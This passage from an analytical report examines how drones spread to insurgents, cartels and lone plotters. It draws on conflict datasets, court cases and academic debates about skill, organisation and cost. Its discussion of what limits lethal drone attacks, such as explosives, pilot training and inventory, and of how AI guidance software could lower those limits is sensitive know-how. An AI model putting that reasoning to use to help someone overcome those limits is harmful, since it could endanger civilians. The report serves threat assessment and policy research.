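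ACLED collects figures on drones and paramotors in the same way, so the two can be compared. Paramotors are motorised paragliders from which Myanmar's soldiers shoot or drop bombs. ACLED records more than 120 uses by the army and at least 70 deaths, or about 0.58 deaths per use, compared with 0.34 for the army's drones. But the army mostly flies paramotors where its opponents can't shoot them down, so the gap may be due as much to location as to the weapon. Guns and vehicles would be a more useful comparison for a lone actor, but none of these sources gives a matching rate for them.

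Insurgents' drones probably directly cause only a very small share of the deaths from insurgent violence in Africa. Even at the highest rate in the table, 0.79 deaths per attack, the 235 drone attacks by JNIM and the FLA would have killed about 186 people in a little over three years. *Mounting Fatalities Linked to Militant Islamist Violence in Africa Amid Shifting Tactics* (allAfrica, 2026), an Africa Center analysis, links militant Islamist groups in Africa to 23,872 deaths in the past year alone.

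However, deaths are an incomplete measure of harm. The 121 Colombian attacks wounded 145 people, seven times as many as they killed. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) describes how a Mexican cartel, La Nueva Familia Michoacana, bombed several towns over 72 hours in March 2024 to frighten residents into leaving. In Myanmar, resistance groups have flown unarmed drones over army bunkers to wear down the soldiers inside, and ACLED credits drones with the capture of one town without a gunfight.

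### Why the totals differ

Some of the disagreement comes from rules for merging events. ACLED (2026) records one event for all air or drone strikes by the same actors on the same day in the same place. Ten drones therefore count as one event if they hit one base in an afternoon, but as ten if they hit ten villages. During the 72 hours in Mexico, the cartel's attacks were recorded as 15 incidents, but it dropped more than 20 explosives by one account in Small Wars Journal and more than 40 by another.

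ACLED also files drone attacks under different headings. It records an event as a battle when a group uses drones during a gunfight, and it has a separate category for disrupted weapons, which covers drones that defenders stop before they do any harm. A search for drone strikes alone misses both. The undercount is probably large in Myanmar, where the resistance used drones heavily in the battles of its main offensive in late 2023. Haugstvedt includes interceptions, which make up 37 percent of his total, or about 420 attacks. Most of these would fall outside ACLED's category for air and drone strikes.

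The meaning of "drone incident" varies too. In March 2026 The Guardian reported 16 incidents involving ISWAP, of which ten were attacks and six were surveillance or intelligence-gathering. Eight months later, the count of attacks alone was 15, which is higher than the March count of attacks but lower than the March count of all incidents.

ACLED's total of 469 groups counts a village militia that attacked once the same as the Houthis. Myanmar's resistance consists of hundreds of separate groups, so that war alone may account for a large part of the total. Mexico, by contrast, may be undercounted, because unidentified groups can't be listed.

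Some datasets exclude whole classes of attacker. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's drone dataset, which UCDP (2022) documents for 2001 to 2021, contains only events that researchers can link to a conflict on the programme's lists, so it would omit an attack by a lone actor with no connection to those conflicts. Small Wars Journal reports an estimate that Mexican cartels account for about 13 percent of drone attacks by organisations that the United States designates as terrorist. Myanmar's resistance groups aren't on the US list, so the world total behind that percentage leaves out one of the most intense drone campaigns anywhere. The Mexican count may be too broad, because it appears to include all 221 incidents, 136 of them by unidentified groups that may not be on the list.

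Better reporting can make drone attacks appear to increase. Haugstvedt at first left out incidents that appeared only on social media and later added them. Mexico's army did not publicly acknowledge that cartel drones had killed soldiers until August 2024, according to KEDT (2026), a public broadcaster in Texas. Still, better reporting is unlikely to explain all of the rise in Colombia, where one office counted 49 attacks one year and 121 the next.

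A rise in drone attacks does not show that there are more attacks overall, because a group may use a drone where it would once have used a mortar. Figures from Colombia allow a partial test. EFE's *Más territorio y más drones* (2026) reports a study by the think tank Fundación Ideas para la Paz in which attacks on the security forces rose by 62 percent and drone attacks by 132 percent. If both figures cover the same period and all the drone attacks were on security forces, other attacks must also have risen unless drones made up at least 47 percent of attacks at the start ($0.62/1.32$). A share that high seems unlikely, so drones probably did not just replace other methods. But drones may not have caused the overall rise, because peace talks had collapsed and armed groups had expanded into new areas.

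### What the data mean for the three claims

The data strongly support the claim that more actors can obtain drones, at least for armed groups. Even if half of the 469 groups in ACLED's count were in Myanmar, more than 200 groups elsewhere would have had a drone and a way to attack with it.

The evidence that more actors can use drones to kill is weaker. ACLED lists a group once it has attacked with a drone, whether or not anyone is hurt, so JNIM's failed first attempt would have qualified it. JNIM's later record shows that a group can improve a great deal in three years, but JNIM is the most prolific user in its region, so it is a poor guide to the typical group on the list.

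Whether drones will increase the number of people killed remains open. Deaths from terrorism worldwide fell by 28 percent in 2025, to 5,582, according to Vision of Humanity's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but western fatalities surge* (2026). Its definition must be much narrower than the Africa Center's, whose total for Africa alone is four times as high. In the same year, 58 more groups began attacking with drones. The fall has many possible causes and might have been larger without drones. But drone attacks kill well under one person each on average, so they would have to become far more common or far more lethal to change the worldwide total much.

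Nearly all of this evidence concerns armed groups, most of them at war. Lone actors and small cells rarely appear, partly because some datasets exclude them and partly because few of their plots have ended in an attack.

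## Why have most plots outside war zones failed?

Most known drone plots by lone actors and small cells outside war zones ended in arrests before an attack began. In the table, the entries for Venezuela and Queensland come from Paterson and Khalil, and those for Britain and Belgium come mainly from Dass. The American entries come from the prosecutors' statements and news reports discussed below. The last four cases are allegations.

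| Case | Role of the drone | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdaus, United States, 2011 | To carry explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol | He had an aircraft, and explosives that the FBI controlled | Undercover operation |
| Venezuela, 2018 | To kill President Nicolás Maduro | Attackers launched two drones with explosives | The attack itself failed |
| Al Bared, Britain, 2023 | For Islamic State to use abroad | A prototype | Arrest |
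| Philippi, Tennessee, 2024 | To carry explosives into an electrical substation | He reached the launch site | Informants and an undercover operation |
| Belgium, 2025 | To attack the prime minister and other politicians | Suspects had 3D-printed some parts | Arrests |
| Queensland, 2025 | To carry an explosive device | Suspects had explosives and an armed drone | Arrests |
| White House event, 2026 | To force an evacuation, so that gunmen could shoot people as they left | Suspects had guns, and one said he had a drone | Arrests, after the FBI learned of the plan four days ahead |
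| Brydon, Maine, arrested 2024 | To drop explosives near homes in a local dispute | Several attacks, with no reported deaths | Arrest, after an 18-month investigation |

### How the plots ended

The two American convictions are very similar. According to the US Justice Department's *Ashland Man Sentenced for Plotting Attack on Pentagon and U.S. Capitol* (2012), Rezwan Ferdaus ordered an aircraft himself but asked people he believed were members of al-Qaeda to supply the explosives. They were undercover FBI employees, and agents arrested him shortly after the delivery. A judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

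Skyler Philippi also obtained his own drone and ordered explosives from undercover FBI employees, according to the Justice Department's *Columbia Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Use a Weapon* (2025). In June 2024 he had told one informant that he wanted to carry out a mass shooting, and in July he discussed attacking substations with another. Undercover employees went with him to the planned attack site that November. Agents arrested him after he had switched on the drone but before he had attached the explosive device.

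The main case from 2026 is an alleged plot against a cage-fighting event at the White House on 14 June. The Justice Department's *Five Men Arrested and Charged in Plot* lists rifles, pistols and ammunition that agents seized from the suspects. The evidence about drones is much weaker, consisting largely of messages in which the suspects discussed getting them. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, concluded from the charging documents that the drones were the least developed part of the plan, and that investigators rather than drone-detection equipment had stopped the plot.

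Later arrests added a little evidence about drones. The Justice Department's *FBI Arrests Two More Men in Washington and Missouri* alleges that one man conspired to obtain and fly armed drones and that another agreed to make parts. Agreeing to make parts is far short of having a working weapon, so DroneXL's conclusion still holds.

The guns alone could have been enough for an attack. Prosecutors allege that one intended sniper arranged another lift to Washington after losing contact with his driver, whom police had arrested (Justice Department, *Federal Grand Jury Indicts 8 Men in Conspiracies*, 2026). The US attorney said it is "never going to be clear" what would have happened, though he thought it likely that someone was on the way to do something (Smyth, *2 of 8 men charged in alleged plot*, 2026). Two of the eight men pleaded not guilty in July.

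Police did not prevent the attacks in Venezuela and Maine. Paterson and Khalil link the Venezuelan attack to defectors from the country's armed forces. Defectors would have had military training and perhaps military contacts, so the attack is a poor guide to what an untrained person could do.

The Maine case is closer to the lone actor in most threat assessments, except that the motive was a quarrel over town politics. The Associated Press' *Maine man made homemade bombs and dropped some from drones, officials say* (2024) reported that nobody was hurt. But WGAN's *Aroostook County man faces 34 federal charges for alleged improvised drone attacks* (2026) reported allegations that Joshua Brydon injured and intimidated four people, delivering some explosives by drone and placing or throwing others by hand. Neither report mentions a death. If the allegations are true, one person without an organisation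 carried out several drone attacks in a peaceful country. A search for terrorist plots could easily miss a case like this.

### Are lethal materials the binding constraint?

Scott Stewart, a security analyst, has argued since 2018 that a lack of munitions limits drone attacks outside war zones more than a lack of aircraft does. In his Stratfor column *When Drones Attack* (2018), he observed that armed groups had been dropping military munitions from commercial drones. Outside a war zone, such munitions are hard to get and substitutes are hard to make. He still expected drone attacks to become more common and eventually pose a global problem.

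Stewart (2025), in *Drone Threat 2025*, reconsidered this after three years of full-scale war in Ukraine and kept the main conclusion that a drone, however cheap, is only as lethal as its payload. Ukrainian workshops print some of their own munitions but fill them with military explosives. Mexican cartels make more of theirs from scratch, and the results are much weaker, which may partly explain why only about one in eight recorded cartel drone incidents killed anyone. Stewart also points to the many failed bomb plots in Western countries and to terrorists' growing preference for guns, vehicles and knives, a shift that would be surprising if explosives were easy to obtain.

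Ferdaus and Philippi fit the argument fairly well. Both could get an aircraft, and both turned to strangers for high explosives. But the FBI supplied or controlled the explosives, so nobody knows whether either man would have found another source. Philippi had also bought some explosive material on his own, for simpler bombs.

The scarcity of military explosives may also have helped the police find plotters. Anyone who needs such explosives has to ask around, however cheap aircraft become, and some of the people who offer to help will be informants. Plotters who can buy everything from a shop have little reason to confide in anyone.

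The Queensland case is the hardest for Stewart's argument to explain. Paterson and Khalil report that the seven people arrested there had explosive material, homemade guns and a device already mounted on a drone. If so, they had solved the problem he considers decisive, and were stopped because they were detected. The device might also have failed or done little damage. The Maine case supports a narrower version of his argument, that one person can make explosives but explosives that reliably kill are much harder to get.

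So getting lethal materials is probably the main obstacle for many lone actors, but not all. The argument is mainly about killing people. Stewart can foresee attacks on infrastructure and aviation in which limited munitions would matter less, though he declines to discuss them in public.

The shortage of lethal materials could also ease. Stewart wants governments to stop military munitions from leaking out of war zones, which would matter less if munitions were already plentiful elsewhere. Cheap drones can reduce the shortage by carrying weapons across borders. Dass describes an Islamic State cell in the Indian state of Gujarat that received weapons this way in 2025, although it still needed a supplier on the other side.

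### Have drone plots risen sharply?

Dass, like Paterson and Khalil, puts more weight on motivation and knowledge. He sees rising intent and argues that instructions circulating online are rapidly lowering the technical barrier. Paterson and Khalil state that the number of violent plots involving drones has "increased sharply over the past five years".

Their text supports this with examples and not with annual totals. It is still possible to count the examples. For 2016 to 2020 they name three cases with a drone: the attempt on Maduro, the surveillance before the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, and an incident at a power station in Pennsylvania. For 2021 to 2025 they name seven:

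- an attack on Iraq's prime minister in 2021
- Al Bared's arrest in 2023
- a plot against a Pride parade in Arizona, Philippi's plot, and reconnaissance before an attempt on Donald Trump's life, all in 2024
- the Belgian and Queensland cases in 2025

An increase from three to seven is more than a doubling, but the numbers are small. If the underlying rate had not changed, each of the ten cases would have been equally likely to fall in either period. The chance of seeing seven or more in the later one would then be

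$$\frac{120 + 45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} = \frac{176}{1024} \approx 17\%.$$

This favors their claim because it treats the examples as a complete list, and writers warning about a current threat naturally choose recent cases. The seven also include an attack by Iraqi insurgents, Al Bared's building for a war abroad, and the Trump case, in which the drone was only for reconnaissance. Excluding these leaves four plots to attack with a drone, compared with at most two in the earlier period.

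Some evidence points the other way. Paterson and Khalil cite a 2022 FBI statement that the bureau was tracking several domestic plots to arm drones, and most of those are presumably missing from the list. The White House case adds another plot in 2026. But the FBI statement can't show a trend without a comparable figure for earlier years. The public database *Targeted Small Drone Attacks on Civilians* can't show one either, because it records attacks but not foiled plots, and its compilers call it incomplete.

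Some increase would also be likely even if terrorists had no special interest in drones, because police will find more of them in suspects' homes as more people own them. Dass includes a 2024 Indonesian plot against the Pope in which police found a small drone among the weapons, but its purpose was unclear. He also includes a 14-year-old in Türkiye who had manuals on drones and bomb-making. Both cases are concerning, but counting them with Philippi's plot would make the trend look stronger than it is.

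Drone plots have probably become more common, then, but "sharply" goes further than the published cases allow.

There is better evidence that technical knowledge is spreading, since supporters of Islamic State have been publishing drone manuals since 2024. It is less clear whether novices can use them. Al Bared was a doctoral student in engineering, and the Belgian suspects included a cybersecurity student, which suggests that instructions had not yet made expertise unnecessary, though two cases can't settle this. Dass and Stewart could both be right, because someone may learn from a manual how to prepare a drone and still lack military explosives.

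### What a run of failures can show

Paterson and Khalil warn against treating past failures as the limit of what extremists might do. They are right that the failures are weak evidence of safety, but for the same reasons the plots are also weak evidence of danger.

Undercover operations are one reason. SecurityWeek described the Ferdaus case as one of many in which the FBI took credit for foiling a plot it had created. The Justice Department maintains that Ferdaus conceived the plan alone and that undercover employees told him more than 25 times that he could back out. These positions are partly compatible, since Ferdaus may well have wanted to carry out the attack but been unable to without the FBI. The case is therefore good evidence of his intent but poor evidence that he was capable of the attack.

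Such operations also inflate the failure rate. When Philippi was arrested, the attorney general said that the FBI ["had already compromised his plot"]. A plot in this position has almost no chance of success but still counts as a failure. Without these plots, the record would contain fewer plots but would be less reassuring, because a smaller share of them would have failed.

Undetected plans distort the record differently, because someone who buys a drone, gives up after a month and tells nobody will never appear in a court file. A deadly drone attack in a peaceful country would be very hard to miss. The list of deadly attacks is therefore probably much more complete than the list of attempts, and the true failure rate may be even higher than it looks. But some of the undetected plans may still be in preparation, and small non-fatal attacks may never reach the national news.

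There are also too few cases to rule out a fairly high success rate. The table has six plots to attack with a drone outside a war zone, not counting Al Bared and the Maine case, in which the reported charges don't include attempted murder. The Arizona plot makes seven, and none of them killed anyone. If each had the same independent chance $p$ of killing somebody, the chance that all seven would fail is $(1-p)^7$, which stays above 5 percent for any $p$ up to about 35 percent. Without Ferdaus and Philippi, that limit rises to about 45 percent. The true figure is probably far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from what is known about explosives and policing, not from these seven failures.

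Rare, large attacks are even harder to rule out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plot in 50 succeeds and kills 50 people. The average would be one death per plot, well above the 0.35 deaths per incident in Mexico. But the chance of seeing no deaths in seven plots would still be 87 percent ($0.98^7$), so a clean record of this length would be likely whether the danger was negligible or quite serious.

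### Surveillance and fear

A drone that carries only a camera needs no lethal materials, so Stewart's constraint doesn't apply to it. In 2018 he considered commercial drones more useful for surveillance than for attack, and by 2025 he was reporting that burglars used them to study expensive houses.

The Christchurch attack was the deadliest of the domestic cases involving a drone that Paterson and Khalil list. Brenton Tarrant used a drone to observe his targets beforehand, then killed 51 people with guns. Dass describes a similar plan in Michigan, where a National Guard member allegedly used a drone to study a military base while planning a mass shooting for Islamic State. Police arrested him in 2025.

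The drone's contribution in such cases is uncertain. Tarrant could have scouted the mosques on foot, and his guns would have been just as lethal. A drone makes more difference at a site that a stranger cannot enter, or where lingering would attract attention. A drone used for scouting may therefore contribute to deaths without appearing in any count of drone attacks.

Flying a drone without being identified also seems much easier than preparing an attack in secret. Paterson and Khalil cite about 350 drone intrusions at 100 American military installations in 2024 in which the authorities could not identify the operators. The intrusions have no clear link to extremism, and some of the operators were probably careless hobbyists. These cases suggest that police stopped drone plots by finding the plotters, and that they would not have the same success against people who only want to use drones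 to observe.

Frightening or disrupting people can be just as easy. Drone sightings closed major London airports in 2018 and 2019 and grounded flights at many European airports in 2025, without an explosion. One person with an ordinary consumer product can do this kind of harm. Police1's *What happens when a drone stalks you?* (2025) describes a woman in Virginia whose stalker harassed her with a drone, in a case that ended in a conviction.

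Stewart and Dass both think panic could exceed the physical damage, and Dass attributes this partly to heavy media coverage. This is plausible but remains a forecast. Airport closures are weak evidence for it because they reflect the authorities' caution more than passengers' fear.

A plot may also spread fear without reaching its target. The White House case drew national attention to drones even though the suspects had hardly begun to prepare any. DroneXL criticised people who dismissed the plot for that reason, since the guns were real. It also disagreed with people who thought the plot justified all the spending on drone defences.

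## Do skill and organisation matter more than price?

Researchers disagree about how far cheap technology can make up for a lack of skill or organisation. Aum Shinrikyo crashed both of its helicopters despite having money and members, and Skyler Philippi had a drone but no organisation behind him. Sceptics hold that drones achieve little without trained people, supporting infrastructure and an industry to build them. Others reply that violent groups can do a great deal with consumer products because they need much less from a drone than an air force does.

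### The sceptical theory

Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, challenged the common assumption among international relations scholars that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised economy. Drawing on management research, they argued that designing and building an advanced weapon takes laboratories, test sites, factories and experience that a country can't easily borrow from other fields, and that a country that has the weapon still needs an organisation and infrastructure to use it. In Good Authority's *So what if Iranian drones did strike Syria?* (2016), they call this second difficulty an "ecosystem challenge", a term from the business scholar Ron Adner.

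Large military drones need extensive support. Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, put the ground staff for a single high-end American drone at 300 to 600 skilled people. The United States had more experience than any other country but still attributed 40 percent of its drone crashes to human error. Gilli and Gilli argue that Israel, which had flown drones since the 1970s, learned to exploit them fully only after its poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006.

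They tested the theory on three types of drone: surveillance aircraft, uncrewed combat aircraft and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target. The United States, Britain, Germany and France had all struggled to produce or adopt such systems. France funded surveillance drones from the late 1990s, failed repeatedly, and in 2013 decided to buy American ones. Since all four countries are rich and have strong arms industries, poorer countries should struggle even more.

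That reasoning works only if everyone wants the same sort of drone. Gilli and Gilli chose advanced systems because they were asking whether drones would shift power between states, so they could reasonably dismiss "toy-like" models. An armed group that wants to watch a road or harass an outpost does not need satellites or 300 technicians.

They did consider such groups briefly, in an article for The Diplomat. They accepted that terrorists don't need sophisticated aircraft but thought mortars and car bombs "much more cost effective", though they gave no figures. They also predicted that drones would not promote regional instability even if non-state actors used them.

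Some of their judgements about states are out of date. In the same article, they noted that Turkey had been unable to produce its own version of the Predator, a 20-year-old American drone. By 2025, Turkey was the biggest supplier of drones to Africa, where at least 31 countries had acquired them (Dass, 2025, *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack*). Turkey has a substantial industrial base, so its success is compatible with the claim that production needs industry. But Turkey overcame the obstacle much sooner than the article implied.

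In the conclusion of an early draft of their article, which Anderson (2014) reproduces in *Readings*, Gilli and Gilli conceded that breakthroughs might make drones cheaper and easier to build, though they thought history gave reason to doubt it. Both were still sceptical about the larger claims six years after the article appeared, when they and three co-authors published *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022).

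### Adoption capacity

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed a related idea, adoption-capacity theory, in a 2010 book. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises it, a state or other actor that wants to adopt a military innovation needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates.

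In this theory, organisation can be an obstacle as well as an asset, because established organisations resist innovations that upset their routines. Horowitz tested this on suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a group to change its methods. He inferred from data on 233 terrorist groups that less flexible groups were less likely to adopt it. He used age to measure flexibility, assuming that older groups are less flexible.

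Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, agreed that organisation constrains drone warfare but rejected Horowitz's test. Horowitz had counted every group's age up to 2006, even if the group had already dissolved, so a group that existed only in 1983 had an age of 23. Gilli and Gilli argued that this measured when a group was founded more than how bureaucratic it was. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 were founded after the September 11 attacks, when the method was already well known among militants.

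They also objected that Horowitz assumed groups that hadn't adopted suicide bombing were unable to, when some may not have wanted to. To account for motive, they added a measure of how mechanised each group's enemy was, reasoning that a group facing a well-armoured army has more reason to try unusual tactics. With that measure included, the key variable in Horowitz's theory was statistically insignificant in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that tanks have little to do with the police stations and bases that suicide bombers usually attack. That is a fair criticism of their measure, but it doesn't fix the problem with his own.

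The same two problems arise with drones. Groups founded in the past decade started out when cheap drones were available and there were plenty of examples to copy, so they may use drones more because of when they formed than because they are flexible. And a group without armed drones may prefer other weapons. Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, holds territory and has recruited engineers, and it used a drone to coordinate and film an assault in January 2020. Yet Dass wrote in October 2025 that it had not attacked with an armed drone, so a strong organisation was not enough, whether the group lacked the ability or chose not to.

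Horowitz later studied drones directly with Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann. In War on the Rocks, they write that they examined six contexts, from conflict between states to terrorism, and found that the effects of drones depended on context more than either side of the debate had acknowledged.

### The case for good-enough technology

In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed technologies from open ones by who has access to them. Closed technologies such as nuclear weapons and radar were expensive, secret and difficult to develop, so governments could keep them scarce for much of the twentieth century. Open technologies spread through ordinary commerce, and hobbyists and consumers find new uses for them. She thinks today's digital technologies are more like dynamite than tanks or aircraft carriers.

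Dynamite is one of the two main historical cases in Audrey Kurth Cronin's *Power to the People*, which Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) review and debate with her in *Roundtable XII-14*. Alfred Nobel intended dynamite for industry. Armies found it unsuitable for the long-range artillery they wanted, but revolutionaries in several countries took it up, and its commercial value made governments slow to restrict it. By this account, a weapon can matter a great deal to terrorists even if armies have little use for it. This challenges any theory that judges drones by whether they meet an air force's needs.

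Cronin's theory of "lethal empowerment" predicts that violent groups will adopt technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple, portable, useful for several purposes and symbolically powerful. Deborah Avant, a reviewer in the roundtable, objected that nearly all these features also make a technology good for peaceful innovation. Smartphones, for example, have most of them. The criteria are therefore better at predicting which technologies will become popular than which of those will be used to kill people.

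Avant also asked why the book focused on dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. Cronin answered that no other firearm had had as much impact as the Kalashnikov, and that she had also examined explosives that failed to catch on, such as guncotton and gelignite. Those failures are useful for comparison, but a theory based mainly on two exceptional successes may still make it seem that available weapons lead to violence more easily than they usually do.

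Her boldest claim is that individuals and small groups can now mobilise people, project power and integrate complex systems, all of which once took a national army. The plots outside war zones fit this claim poorly. A lone actor can buy a product whose systems somebody else has integrated, but that is a much narrower ability than an army's.

Chávez and Swed, in *Off The Shelf* (2020), apply a similar argument to drones. They think scholars had understated the threat by ignoring commercial models or grouping them with military ones. They found three non-state users of military-grade drones (Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis), all with Iranian support. Their data for 1994 to 2019 covered 40 groups when they included commercial technology. Much of the disagreement with Gilli and Gilli therefore arises because the two sides mean different aircraft.

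Their case is based on what a group needs a drone to do. Libyan rebels used a small commercial drone in 2011 to find enemy positions, and a person with a stake in its manufacturer said they needed barely a day of training. Despite that stake, the claim is believable for reconnaissance. A group like this can also tolerate failure, because it can try again after a crash, and a dramatic film of one success may be worth several lost drones.

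The evidence is thinner for attacks meant to kill outside a war zone. Chávez and Swed write that there is ample evidence that groups have overcome the problem of explosives, but their example is a failed attempt by military defectors to kill Nicolás Maduro in 2018.

Chávez and Swed's statistical work also suggests that organisation matters more than cheap access alone would imply. Across 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019, they found that ties to other groups were the strongest predictor of adopting drones. Groups were also more likely to adopt them if they had Iranian sponsorship, trafficked drugs or attacked more intensively. Because a consumer drone costs roughly the same for every buyer, its price can help explain why drones spread after 2013, but not why only some groups adopted them. Ties may matter because groups share knowledge through them, although well-connected groups are probably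 also larger and better documented, which would exaggerate the correlation.

### Islamic State and the Houthis

Islamic State is the best case for both theories. It had no state sponsor and relied on products anyone could buy, as Cronin and Chávez and Swed would expect. It also had a specialised unit, a central bureaucracy and front companies, as the sceptics would expect. Chávez and Swed date its first use of drones to 2013 and say it spent two years using them only for purposes such as surveillance before arming any. At its peak in spring 2017, it was carrying out 60 to 100 armed drone attacks a month. According to a Hoover Institution paper, the unit also kept detailed records of its operations in order to improve them, which depends on organisation rather than the price of a drone.

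Earlier groups help to separate the effects of organisation and price. Al-Qaeda and the FARC, a large Colombian insurgency, were both disciplined and well funded. Osama bin Laden reportedly discussed a drone attack on the 2001 G8 summit in Italy, but al-Qaeda settled on more familiar methods. Colombian soldiers seized nine drones from the FARC in 2002, long before armed drones became common in that war. Good consumer drones were therefore probably necessary for a programme like Islamic State's, but most groups that could buy the same models never came close to its scale.

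The results also count against the claim that mortars and car bombs were better value. Islamic State had both and still invested heavily in drones. Braun's *Miniature Menace* quotes the American general Raymond Thomas, who recalled 70 drones in the air within 24 hours on a day in early 2017 when the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. The low death tolls in most drone campaigns fit the sceptics' view better. But a weapon that kills few people can still be worth having if it slows an army down, finds its positions or supplies propaganda.

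The Houthis instead had help from Iran. Chávez and Swed argue that few groups have military drones because these drones are expensive and heavily regulated, so a group needs a state to provide them. Iran also trains the groups it supplies, through the Quds Force, the branch of its Revolutionary Guards that works with foreign allies. The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, says this training passes on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by practice and can't easily put in a manual.

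State sponsorship therefore supplies what Gilli and Gilli considered hard to obtain. Anderson foresaw a similar arrangement among governments, comparing buyers of American drones to Apple TV owners, who buy a modest device and in effect rent the network behind it. An armed group can use a state's factories and instructors instead of developing its own. The sceptical theory still explains why the Houthis needed Iran, but it offers little reassurance when a state is willing to help.

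It is harder to establish how much the Houthis can do by themselves. They claimed the September 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, which analysts estimated cut world oil supply by 5 percent for several days, but the United States blamed Iran, so the attack is not a reliable measure of Houthi skill.

Sponsored groups can also train others. Dass reports that, despite deep ideological differences, the Houthis passed drone expertise to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, which has used armed drones since 2023. According to the United Nations, that branch then trained several hundred al-Shabaab fighters in Yemen, though not necessarily in drones. Iranian help may therefore reach groups that Iran never chose to support.

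### Learning in the Sahel

Valens Global's *VNSAs as Deadly Early Adopters* (2021) describes technology adoption by violent groups as a curve divided into stages. A group's success rate improves markedly only at the third stage, called breakthrough. In the fourth, governments and companies respond with countermeasures. Dass applies the same scheme to Africa and suggests that surveillance flights may be an early sign of later attacks. The scheme can explain Islamic State's two years of surveillance, but it sets no time limit for any stage, so al-Shabaab's long delay can't be evidence against it.

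The Sahel allows a closer look at how groups learn, because several there took up drones within a few years of one another. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, analysed 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and July 2026. They estimate that each new capability took months to years to prepare. By their estimate, JNIM's first drone attack took about three months and its more complex operations of June 2025 took about 14. The FLA, the separatist movement in Mali, launched about 25 drones in March 2026 and may have begun preparing 20 months earlier. It used 18 pilots, so the operation was closer to a stack than to a true swarm.

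Nobody observed this preparation. Lyammouri and Milnes inferred it by working backwards from each attack, using published information about training in Ukraine, which they adjusted for ten local differences such as heat, dust and access to simulators. Their method assumes that Sahelian groups train in much the same way as Ukrainians, so it can't test whether that training is necessary. A group willing to accept more misses might start attacking after half the training.

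The dates of the attacks are firmer evidence. Lyammouri and Milnes report that the gap between one group showing a capability and another matching it has shrunk to as little as two months. If the capability takes a year to build, the second group must have started before it saw the first succeed, or had help. If it takes less time, the model overstates how much preparation is necessary. Lyammouri and Milnes believe that groups are usually developing their next capability before they reveal the current one. There is also some evidence of help. Dass reports that an officer linked to the FLA's drone operations joined JNIM in mid-2024, and that JNIM's drone activity then increased.

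The difference between these two groups is the hardest thing for a simple price theory to explain. JNIM began using drones about ten months before the FLA's predecessors and carries out the most drone attacks in the region, yet it has shown no new capability for over a year. The FLA attacks less often but has advanced further. Both could buy commercial drones. The FLA may have had better teachers, since Ukrainians allegedly trained its fighters. JNIM may be content with simple methods that use up less equipment, so its plateau does not prove that it has reached the limit of its ability.

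Operators seem to be improving across the region. Lyammouri and Milnes classify about 71 percent of operators as basic in 2024 but only 43 percent in 2025, and they project that advanced operators will carry out one attack in four. Part of this change could come from a shift in which groups were attacking. If more skilled groups account for a larger share of incidents, average skill rises even if no individual pilot has improved.

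They also judge that inventory now limits these groups more than capability does. The groups have demonstrated advanced methods but would need an industry or a state sponsor to use them in large numbers. This supports part of Gilli and Gilli's argument, though here industry matters for quantity rather than sophistication. It also makes price and supply more important than the rest of the evidence suggests, because a group that has already trained its pilots may be able to carry out more attacks if it has more drones.

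The judgement is less certain than it sounds, however. Lyammouri and Milnes list a shortage of operators, along with equipment supply and reliability, among the reasons the FLA made so few recorded drone strikes during a large offensive in April 2026. A lack of skill may therefore still limit the most advanced group in their study.

### If software supplied the skill

Better software would most weaken the part of the sceptical theory that depends on human skill. In 2014 Anderson thought automation might eventually make drones easier to use, though not soon. It has since done so. If the guidance products that companies now make for armed forces became generally available, groups would lose fewer drones in training and need less time and space to practise.

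Software that let one person supervise five drones might reduce the size of an organisation only modestly. With it, the FLA's operation in March 2026 would have needed five pilots instead of 18. But Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that a wider team of about 54 people supported those pilots, so the total would fall from 72 to 59, or by 18 percent. If the 54 already includes the pilots, the reduction is 24 percent. The estimate comes from Ukrainian practice, and an armed group might manage with fewer people, but most of the people it includes are not pilots.

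Even with cheap autonomy, a small group would still have to find money and suppliers, move equipment without losing it, repair it and handle explosives. It would also have to gather information, choose when to act and work out why the last attempt failed. Software may help with planning and record-keeping, but the group must still recruit people it can trust not to talk to the police.

For groups short of drones, better guidance could matter more because each drone would be more likely to succeed. If guidance raised their success rate as much as the Ukrainian estimates suggest, they could get several times as many successes from their existing stock. Those estimates come from an army with a large support system, so an insurgency would probably gain less. Still, software could ease the inventory limit that Lyammouri and Milnes describe, even if drones got no cheaper.

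Armed groups wouldn't need the best software any more than they need the best aircraft. An article in War on the Rocks points out that groups willing to accept imprecision can use less capable models than an army would. In 2019, Cronin expected non-state groups to use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but thought them unlikely to adopt full artificial intelligence. The prediction about full artificial intelligence looks less safe than the other now that capable AI models are free to download.

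The groups most likely to benefit are those that already have members, money and explosives but few good pilots. If software replaces piloting skill, isolated groups should improve almost as quickly as well-connected ones, and the link that Chávez and Swed found between alliances and drone adoption should weaken. Their data end in 2019, too early to show this. Software would help a lone actor fly a drone, but they would still have to obtain explosives and avoid detection without help.

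## Does a lower barrier lead to more attacks?

Software that makes a drone easier to fly doesn't supply explosives, so its effect on the number of people able to carry out a lethal attack depends on who already has explosives. That number could multiply or stay the same. Even if it grew, attacks would not necessarily increase, because some of the newly capable people would have used another weapon anyway, and defenders can use cheap technology too.

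### From willing to capable

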